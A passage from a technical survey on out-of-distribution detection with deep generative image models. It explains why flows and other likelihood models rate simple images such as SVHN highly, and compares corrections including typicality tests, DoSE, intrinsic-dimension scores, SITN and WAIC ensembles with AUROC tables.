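The evaluation is also flawed because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar test images with the model's training images instead of held-out ones. With Glow and FLIF, held-out CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images, where an unbiased test would give about 0.5. For PixelCNN++ the figure was 0.514, and that model still reached 0.929 against SVHN, so the flaw cannot explain most of the gain. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020), Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues repeated the PNG version with Glow and measured an AUROC of 0.754 on SVHN, not far below the original 0.787.

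A later run with a hierarchical VAE instead of Glow reached 0.833 against SVHN. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea of a complexity correction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

### Why flows reward smooth images

Background and file size predict the likelihood that a flow assigns. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) identifies a mechanism for this dependence in the coupling layers, which shift and scale half of the values using the other half. A large scale raises the volume term, but it also pushes the output away from zero, where the latent Gaussian is densest. It therefore raises the likelihood overall only if the shift has already cancelled most of the value, which means that the network has predicted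 the pixels in one half from those in the other.

Suppose a flow has one such layer, whose predictions have a root-mean-square error r, and the layer multiplies the residuals by exp(s). The average log density of each predicted value is then s − ½ exp(2s) r², plus a constant. Its maximum, at s = −log r, is −log r − ½, plus the same constant. Halving the error therefore raises this maximum by log 2, or one bit, per predicted value.

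Hidden and visible pixels often alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. Each hidden pixel then has visible neighbours, usually of a similar colour, so the hidden pixels are predictable in almost any smooth image. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a flow with coupling layers like Glow's, on FashionMNIST, and it also accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

Hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image at a time did not prevent this. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the values of the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top half. When Kirichenko and colleagues made information pass through three layers before it could return to its source, FashionMNIST images became more likely on average than MNIST digits, but a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than faces. Narrowing the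 networks inside the layers had similarly mixed results.

Flows can tell these datasets apart when training explicitly lowers the likelihood of one of them, but ordinary maximum likelihood training does not do this. For any bounded density, Kirichenko and colleagues construct another that agrees with it on every training image but is arbitrarily high at any finite set of other images. Two models can therefore fit a set of faces equally well while one extends its high density to noisy or brighter faces and the other to smooth images of every kind. Which model results depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

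Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far local detail dominates the likelihood. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. A small Glow trained only on 8 × 8 patches gave nearly the same ranking as a full one. The researchers also mixed pairs of images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and the arrangement of shapes from the other. The mixture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the first image's and below 0.05 with the second's, although the mixture looked more like the second.

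Convolutional networks contribute to this because they process small neighbourhoods of pixels. Replacing them with fully connected networks in a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST images from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the model fit the data worse by the usual measure, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

Schirrmeister and colleagues derived two scores from these findings. Their Glow processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two, part of the output goes directly into the latent code and the rest moves on to a coarser scale. The log-likelihood is the sum of one contribution from each scale, c₁ + c₂ + c₃, and c₃ reflects overall shape more than texture. Swapping the last-scale values between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image also swapped the objects they showed. The first score uses c₃ alone. Like the ratio that can be computed within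 a single hierarchical VAE, it needs no second model. The second score subtracts the log-likelihood under another Glow, trained on the much broader Tiny Images. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | PNG correction | Last scale alone | Ratio to Tiny Images Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
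| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.600 | 0.668 |

Both scores do well on SVHN, which differs from CIFAR-10 in both objects and texture. The gains are small on CIFAR-100, which has similar texture but different objects and so tests more directly whether a score depends on what an image depicts. The ratio also requires two models of the same kind. Subtracting the likelihood under PixelCNN++ from the likelihood under Glow gave an AUROC of only 0.166 against SVHN.

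Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features instead of pixels, using EfficientNet, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, to extract them. Flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN reached AUROCs close to 1, but the one trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 0.73 against SVHN.

### Entropy and the average likelihood

Network design cannot be the whole explanation, because the identity behind maximum likelihood also favours simple images. It holds for the distribution q of the unfamiliar inputs as well as for the training data:

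E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log (q(x) / p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the unfamiliar inputs are, and the KL divergence measures how badly the model describes them. The unfamiliar set therefore has the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) < H(p_data) + KL(p_data ‖ p)

For a perfect model the last term is zero, so the unfamiliar set scores higher whenever its entropy is lower than the training set's by more than KL(q ‖ p_data).

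The earlier example of two Gaussians, with variances 1 and 0.25, satisfies this condition. The entropy is 1.419 for the training data and 0.726 for the unfamiliar data, and the difference of 0.693 exceeds the divergence of 0.318. Moving the unfamiliar data's mean from 0 to m leaves its entropy unchanged but adds m²/2 to the divergence, so the training data has the higher average log-likelihood once m exceeds about 0.87.

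Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, propose this as an explanation of the 2018 results, since SVHN and MNIST are visibly simpler than CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. The 2018 figures for Glow are consistent with it. The average code length of house numbers under a flow trained on SVHN is a rough upper bound on their entropy. The CIFAR-10 flow needs at least 0.33 bits per value more than that entropy to encode house numbers, but it needs about 1.4 bits per value more than the upper bound to encode its own test images, so the house numbers still get the higher likelihood. It is unknown how much of the test images' code length is due to entropy and how much to poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments to separate the two, partly because entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

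Likelihood could rank many images correctly even if unfamiliar inputs score higher on average, so they also put a lower bound on the share of errors. Let m be the average amount by which a random unfamiliar input outscores a random familiar one, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. If m is positive, then by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that the unfamiliar input scores higher is at least 1 − σ²/m². When m is five times σ, likelihood ranks at least 96% of pairs wrongly.

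The identity also suggests why ratio scores work. For a general model with density r,

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy has cancelled. A good model of the training data should make KL(q ‖ p) large for unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the ratio as intended. But KL(q ‖ r) must not be large as well. This may be why JPEG2000 failed on MNIST, since a compressor that uses too many bits on digits makes them look familiar. The cancellation can also remove a useful signal. Glow trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 by likelihood with an AUROC of 0.983, because the more varied photographs need more bits. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the PNG correction lowered this to 0.744, although the ratio to the Tiny Images Glow raised it to 1.000.

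Entropy cannot be the full explanation if the two image sets do not overlap. A perfect model of animals and vehicles would then give house numbers zero density, making KL(q ‖ p) infinite and the average log-likelihood minus infinity. Real models give house numbers nonzero density, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

### Adding noise to raise the entropy

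Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, change the images instead of the score. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the average log-likelihood of images drawn from a distribution q is at most −H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of q, and adding noise raises H(q). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of about 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels. Its entropy is log₂(2.56 √(2πe)), or 3.40 bits per value, so no model can average fewer than 3.40 bits per value on images with that noise. The 2018 Glow averages 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images. Consistent with this bound, when Kim and Yoon added noise to SVHN images only, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01.

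When a detector is in use, nobody knows in advance which images should have noise added, so their method, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), sets the amount of noise by comparing each image with the training data. A ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features. For a new image, c is the highest cosine similarity between its features and those of any training image. SPEM adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − c) and takes the likelihood of the noisy image. A similarity of 0.95 gives a standard deviation of 0.02, and a similarity of 0.80 gives 0.08.

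Kim and Yoon tested ten pairs of image sets with ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers, and ran the earlier corrections on the same flow. The table shows AUROCs for five of the pairs.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | SPEM | Similarity c alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
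| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST and FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older corrections fix the likelihood on SVHN but break it on the last pair, where it already worked. SPEM does well in both situations, but unlike the other flow-based scores, it uses a classifier trained on a large outside collection of photographs, and most of its success seems to come from that classifier. The similarity alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs and trailed by 0.0003 on the tenth. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats the similarity alone, and they regard plain likelihood on the same flow as the proper comparison.

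Kim and Yoon also replaced each image entirely with noise whose strength depended on the similarity. This variant scored 0.994 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, slightly better than SPEM. They take this as evidence that entropy rather than content governs the likelihood a flow assigns. The result also means that the flow is hardly needed for this pair, since it never receives the image and its output can depend on the image only through the similarity.

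Kim and Yoon tested whether the flow adds anything when the similarity is less reliable by replacing c with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 0.759. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM then reached 0.816, so the likelihood did contribute. But the same flow scores 0.997 on that pair without any added noise, so using SPEM with a mediocre measure of similarity made detection much worse.

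## Typical sets and volume, from 2019

Corrections for background and complexity treat the high likelihood of an unfamiliar image as an error to subtract. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested instead that we should not expect familiar images to have the highest density. The chance that a model generates an image from a small region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume. A region with extremely high density can therefore hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. The 2018 experiments gave some reason to suspect this, since nobody saw the FashionMNIST flow generate the black image to which it assigned the highest likelihood.

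### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Take a standard Gaussian with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has values, D = 3,072. At distance r from the origin, its log density is

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − r²/2

The density is highest at the origin. But for a sample at distance r from the origin, r² is the sum of 3,072 independent squared values that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Nearly every sample therefore lies close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, with a typical deviation of 0.7. The log-density at the origin is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density higher by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷.

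Samples almost never fall near the origin because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^(D−1). Moving from radius 55.4 to 27.7 raises the log density by about 1,152 nats but lowers the log volume by about 2,129, so a sample is e⁹⁷⁷ times less likely to land in the smaller shell. If the origin stands for a plain grey image, that image has the highest density under the model, but the model almost never generates it.

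Information theory has a name for the region where the samples do fall. The typical set of a distribution p contains the sequences of N inputs whose average negative log-likelihood is within a small ε of the entropy H:

| −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

For large enough N, a sequence drawn from p belongs to this set with probability above 1 − ε. In the Gaussian example, a single input can serve as the sequence because it has 3,072 independent values. The condition becomes ½ |D − r²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √D. The entropy is about 4,359 nats, and the negative log-likelihoods of samples vary around it with a standard deviation of 39 nats. The origin has a negative log-likelihood of 2,823 nats, which is 39 standard deviations below the entropy.

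### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a test for a batch of M inputs. It measures how far the batch's average negative log-likelihood lies from the model's entropy, in either direction:

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H |

The test flags the whole batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold. H can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so they estimated it with the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they drew 50 random batches of size M from 5,000 held-out familiar images and took the 99th percentile of ε̂. The procedure needs no unfamiliar images and works with any model whose likelihood can be computed or approximated.

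Batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that familiar images score 3.5 bits per dimension on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that unfamiliar ones average 2.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one familiar image in nine scores at least 1.1 bits above or below 3.5, as far away as the unfamiliar average. The average of 25 familiar images has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a batch average of 2.4 would be almost eight standard deviations below the mean.

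The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
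| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detects house numbers with certainty from batches of ten images, where plain likelihood had failed completely. But PixelCNN gives NotMNIST letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothes, so larger batches do not help. Glow trained on CelebA has the same problem with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average likelihood of these photographs is closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces is, so no threshold can reject the photographs and keep the faces. By the entropy identity, such a match occurs whenever the outliers' entropy and the model's poor fit to them add up to the training data's average negative log-likelihood.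 For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flags only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images.

A model can contain information that its likelihood value doesn't reflect. Nalisnick and colleagues also ran a test that compares the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. With PixelCNN, it flagged every batch of ten NotMNIST images but only 27% of the batches of ten MNIST images. For flows, they tried a check adapted from Choi and colleagues, which measures how far an image's latent vector lies from the sphere of radius √D. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, this check missed every MNIST batch. It ignores the volume term, which the typicality test includes through the likelihood.

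### Several statistics for a single image

A detector often has to judge one input at a time, and a mixed batch can mislead the typicality test because very likely and very unlikely images cancel out. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a bound that shows the role of batch size. For M familiar inputs, the chance that the average negative log-likelihood misses the true distribution's entropy by more than ε is at most

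[ KL(p_data ‖ p)² + Var(log p(x)) / M ] / ε²

Maximum likelihood training reduces the KL divergence but does nothing directly about the variance, which counts in full when M is 1.

The proposed method, DoSE, computes several statistics of each image and estimates how common each value is among familiar images. The idea comes from physics, where a density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some property, such as energy. For Glow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term. It fits a smooth curve to the training images' values of each statistic, using kernel density estimation, and adds up the three log densities for a new image. A low total marks the image as unfamiliar. For VAEs, it uses five statistics, including the reconstruction term and the KL term of the ELBO.

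Separating the latent and volume terms helps when differences in the two cancel in the total likelihood. The CIFAR-10 images that match faces in total likelihood under the CelebA flow have a different combination of the two terms, so plotting one term against the other separates the two sets. Adding the log densities of the statistics treats them as independent, but they are dependent in Glow because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. A variant uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar values of all the statistics jointly. The table gives AUROCs on single images for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

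| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, density curves | DoSE, joint boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |

The typicality test does better on single SVHN images than its results on pairs might suggest. The single-image results use AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, whereas the results on pairs used one strict threshold with few false alarms. On CelebA and ImageNet, typicality does worse than plain likelihood because it also flags the most likely familiar images as unfamiliar. DoSE improves on both methods, but it barely detects new object classes or upside-down animals and vehicles. It assumes that unfamiliar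 images have unusual values of the chosen statistics, and all three of its statistics for Glow come from the two terms of the likelihood.

### Dense regions with little volume

In the Gaussian example, the dense region lies at the centre of the familiar data. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) consider image sets that do not overlap. They doubt explanations based on typical sets or entropy, which in their view assume an overlap. Their own explanation starts from the idea that natural images lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is the dimension of the surface that contains it. A point on a circle drawn on a flat page has an LID of 1, because one can move along the circle only forwards or backwards.

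A model can put a high density on a low-dimensional surface while giving it almost no probability. Suppose a three-dimensional model places all but a millionth of its probability in a thin sheet, with standard deviation 1 in two directions and 10⁻⁹ in the third. It places the remaining millionth in a needle elsewhere, with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁹ in the other two. The density at the needle's centre is 1,000 times that at the sheet's centre, yet only one sample in a million comes from the needle. Kamkari and colleagues propose that simple images such as house numbers lie in a region like the needle.

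They make the link to probability explicit by considering a small ball around an image. Over a suitable range of sizes, doubling the ball's radius multiplies the probability inside it by about 2 to the power of the LID. The probability near an image should therefore be large only when both the density and the LID are large. This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If the model assigned high density to a surface with more dimensions than the training data, that surface would hold a large share of the probability, and the model would generate images from it.

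Kamkari and colleagues estimate the LID from a trained model:

- For a flow, they run the mapping from latent vector to image and measure how far a small step in the latent vector moves the image in each of D perpendicular directions. These stretch factors are the singular values of the matrix of derivatives. The LID estimate is the number of them above a cutoff τ.
- A diffusion model learns the gradient of the log density at each noise level, and near a surface this gradient points back towards it. They add a little noise to the image many times, collect the gradients and count the independent directions that these span. Subtracting that count from D leaves the directions along the surface.

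The cutoff τ matters because numerical estimates are rarely exactly zero. Kamkari and colleagues choose it so that the average LID of 80 training images matches an independent estimate, made by counting the main directions in which neighbouring training images vary. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, this gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 when τ was fixed at 10⁻¹⁰. The detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its LID exceed their thresholds.

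| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, with LID | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, with LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The scoring method guarantees that the combined score in the last row can never be worse than plain likelihood. Two thresholds can give many detection rates for the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues count the best one. Setting the LID threshold so low that it rejects nothing recovers plain likelihood, so that result is always among the options. The last row therefore doesn't establish an advantage over the background and complexity corrections, which lost accuracy on this pair in the same experiments. A detector in use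 has one fixed pair of thresholds and could do worse than these figures. The separation on SVHN and MNIST is still strong evidence that the LID adds information.

The experiments also complicate the typical-set explanation. The models' own samples almost always received lower likelihoods than both held-out familiar images and unfamiliar ones. A model's samples are typical of it by definition, so the familiar images were not fully typical of these models either. This may be why Nalisnick and colleagues got better results when they estimated the entropy from training images than from samples. Their test on the FashionMNIST Glow missed every NotMNIST batch of 25 when they used samples, but detected every one when they used training images. In practice, the typicality test checks whether a batch's likelihood is unusual for the training data, which does not establish whether the batch lies in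 the model's typical set.

Kamkari and colleagues assume that unfamiliar images either have low likelihood or lie on a surface of lower dimension than the familiar ones. Their estimates of local intrinsic dimension (LID) for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods, although a detector only needs the estimates to rank images correctly. They suggest that the decoder's derivatives could extend the method to VAEs, but they did not test this.

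### Testing the noise behind one image

A flow can also provide many measurements from a single image. *The Signal in the Noise* uses continuous flows, in which a neural network specifies a velocity at every point and time. Following these velocities turns random noise into an image, and following them backwards turns an image into a noise vector z of the same size. If the flow is perfect, familiar images map to draws from a standard Gaussian, so the 3,072 values in each vector should look like independent draws from the same bell curve.

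This is a stricter requirement than lying at the right distance from the origin. A vector whose values are all +1 or −1 has length exactly √3,072, but its values do not follow a bell curve. The method, called SITN, therefore computes two statistics:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values of z with those expected from a standard bell curve.
- The other statistic splits z into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by its mean. Independent Gaussian noise gives a value of about 1, and regular patterns push it higher.

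SITN ranks each of an image's two statistics against the same statistic for held-out familiar images and takes the larger rank as the score. For example, if the two statistics exceed those of 70% and 98% of the familiar images, the score is 0.98.

The researchers trained one flow on each of three image sets and ran all the methods on the same flows. They shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels, because enlarging the smaller images would blur them and make detection trivial. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

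| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

SITN does best on every pair in the table, though its result for faces under the CIFAR-10 flow is modest. DoSE scored 0.976 on that pair with Glow but 0.432 here, so it does not work well with every model and set-up. The researchers also damaged CIFAR-10 test images in 19 ways, including blur, noise and JPEG compression. SITN's average AUROC was 0.85, against 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. SITN detected JPEG compression far better than the others (0.97, against 0.65 for DoSE) but did worse than DoSE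 and typicality on changes of contrast.

SITN depends on the flow turning familiar images into something close to Gaussian noise. The trained flows don't do this for large areas of constant background, which remain visible in z, so SITN can flag ordinary CIFAR-10 images that contain them. SITN also assumes that an unfamiliar image shows up in one of its two statistics. Even with a perfect flow, the theory guarantees only that unfamiliar images as a group do not map to Gaussian noise, so an individual unfamiliar image still can.

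The paper proves a limit on the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set using held-out familiar images, but the limit is loose for small sets. With 5,000 such images and a target rate of 5%, the limit is about 20%, with 95% confidence. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were much closer to their targets. A similar guarantee for missed outliers would require assumptions about what the outliers look like.

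### Comparing batches inside a probabilistic circuit

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* returns to batches but replaces the single likelihood with many likelihoods, each covering some of the variables. A probabilistic circuit is a network that builds a distribution from simpler ones. Its input nodes hold distributions over single variables, its product nodes multiply their inputs, and its sum nodes take weighted averages. The top node gives the likelihood of the whole input, and each lower node gives the likelihood of a subset of the variables.

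The method lists the likelihoods at the input and sum nodes for each input, averages these lists over a batch of T inputs and measures the distance from the average that the circuit itself predicts:

d = ‖μ_circuit − μ_batch‖

The circuit's structure allows both μ_circuit and the expected random variation to be calculated exactly, so the threshold needs no held-out data. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the batch grows. The individual nodes show where a difference lies. When a circuit trained on zeros received eights, the nodes that differed most covered the centre of the image, where an eight has strokes and a zero does not.

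The experiments used five sets of tabular data and black-and-white MNIST digits. In each trial, one class served as familiar and another as unfamiliar, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. These are the averages for the tabular data over 500 trials per pair of classes:

| Batch size T | Outliers detected, node distance | Outliers detected, typicality | False alarms on real data, node distance | False alarms on real data, typicality |
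|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% |

The node distance is useless for single inputs but much better than typicality for batches of ten or more. It detected 71.6% of the outlier batches of ten, only slightly more than the 68.1% detected by maximum mean discrepancy, a general test for comparing two samples. The 71.6% figure is also uncertain, because a comparison of node types in the same paper gives only 36.9% for what appears to be the same configuration.

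The false alarms increase with batch size because no circuit fits its data perfectly, and a large enough batch reveals the misfit. The node distance wrongly flagged 17.8% of familiar batches of 1,000 on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and 82.3% at the full 28 × 28 pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each batch with real training images. The circuit test instead compares each batch with the model's own distribution, and so assumes that the model is accurate. The test also requires discrete variables and cannot distinguish two distributions that produce the same average response at every chosen node.

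## Ensembles, Bayesian models and refitting as measures of a model's own uncertainty

A likelihood comes from one trained model, and another model that fits the training data equally well might assign a different one. Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that two densities can match on every training image and still differ enormously elsewhere. Several groups built detection scores from such differences between models. Models should assign similar likelihoods to a new image that resembles many training images, but training does not force those likelihoods to match on images far from the data. These scores estimate epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about which model is right, instead of relying on density alone.

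Bayesian statistics describes that uncertainty with a posterior distribution over the model's weights θ, given the training data 𝒟:

p(θ|𝒟) ∝ p(𝒟|θ) p(θ)

Weights that explain the data well get a high posterior probability. Nobody can compute the posterior distribution exactly for a large network, so researchers work with a few plausible weight settings.

### WAIC and the ensemble of five flows

Choi and colleagues obtained their weight settings by training the same network five times from different random starting points. They score an input by

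WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

where the mean and the variance run over the five models. A low value marks the input as unfamiliar. The name stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which Watanabe introduced in 2010 to correct for the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. That theory assumes that the new data come from the training distribution, as Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out, so it does not itself justify using WAIC on outliers.

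Suppose that five models give a familiar image log-likelihoods of −98, −99, −100, −101 and −102 nats. The mean is −100 and the variance is 2, so WAIC is −102. The same models give an unfamiliar image −70, −75, −80, −85 and −90. Its mean of −80 is higher than the familiar image's, but its variance of 50 lowers its WAIC to −130, so WAIC correctly ranks the familiar image higher.

This result depends on the units. If each image has 100 values and we divide every log-likelihood by 100, the means shrink by a factor of 100 but the variances shrink by a factor of 10,000. The two scores become −1.0002 and −0.805, and the unfamiliar image again looks like the more familiar one. The same applies to real images. In 2018 the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow was about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. If the models agreed perfectly on the photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats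 on the house numbers, less than 1% of a house number's total log-likelihood, would cancel the gap. In bits per dimension, the standard deviation would have to exceed one bit, over 40% of the total.

Choi and colleagues used Glow for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for FashionMNIST. These are their AUROCs:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Model | Likelihood, one model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
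| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, shrunk | Glow | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images upside down | Glow | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST and NotMNIST | VAE | 0.920 | 0.987 |

The perfect score on SVHN must come from the variance term, because Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging five Glows barely changed the gap. WAIC also detected images that an attacker had altered to raise their likelihood under a VAE trained on MNIST, with an AUROC of 1.000 compared with 0 for the likelihood. But it did no better than chance on upside-down photographs. An ensemble can only expose errors that differ between its members, and five models with the same architecture may all be insensitive to what an image depicts.

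The gain was also negligible in detecting credit card fraud, where Choi and colleagues trained VAEs on normal transactions only. Their ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.947, and a single model reached 0.946. A classifier whose training data included fraud reached 0.991.

Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC worked on SVHN. When they fitted ten Gaussians to overlapping samples from one Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, as the likelihood is. Glow maps SVHN's house numbers closer to the centre of its latent space than photographs, so WAIC should have rated them as more familiar. But they found that the typical distance from the centre varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. This shows where the variance comes from but not why the models differ more on those images. They suggest that the likelihoods of images very different from the training data are sensitive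 to a model's starting weights and settings.

### Weaker results with other models

Ren and colleagues included WAIC among their baselines, using models that differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training data. With five PixelCNNs, they reported an AUROC of only 0.628 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Plain likelihood scored 0.095, so the variance probably helped, but not nearly enough to make a good detector.

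Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had even less success with five VAEs. WAIC scored 0.541 for VAEs trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, whereas Choi and colleagues had measured 0.766 with the same number of VAEs. For VAEs trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.293, well below the likelihood's 0.574. Subtracting the variance seems to have made detection worse there, which would happen if the likelihoods varied more between models for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

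None of these experiments repeats the original exactly, because no one else used five Glows on the same pair. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) observes that WAIC does better on colour images than on greyscale ones. However, its WAIC figures match those of Choi and colleagues, who used Glow for the colour images and VAEs for the greyscale ones, so the kind of model could equally explain the difference. Ren and colleagues' result favours that explanation, because WAIC did poorly even though their images were in colour.

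The perfect score therefore looks specific to those Glow models. An ensemble is not guaranteed to disagree more on unfamiliar images, and in 2026 *The Signal in the Noise* did not consistently find greater disagreement in flow-matching models either. Five models also give a crude estimate of variance. For five independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate is about 70% of the true variance.

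### Sampling the weights of a VAE

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that a detector should drop the unreliable likelihood level altogether and keep only the disagreement. They first turn each model's likelihood into a share of the total over M models:

w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ_j p(x|θ_j)

The score is then

D(x) = 1 / Σ_m w_m²

If all models give x the same likelihood, every share is 1/M and D equals M. If one model accounts for nearly the whole total, D is close to 1. A low D marks the input as unfamiliar. In the earlier example, D is about 2.1 for the familiar image and 1.01 for the unfamiliar one. Adding 1,000 nats to every model's log-likelihood for an image would leave D unchanged but raise WAIC by 1,000.

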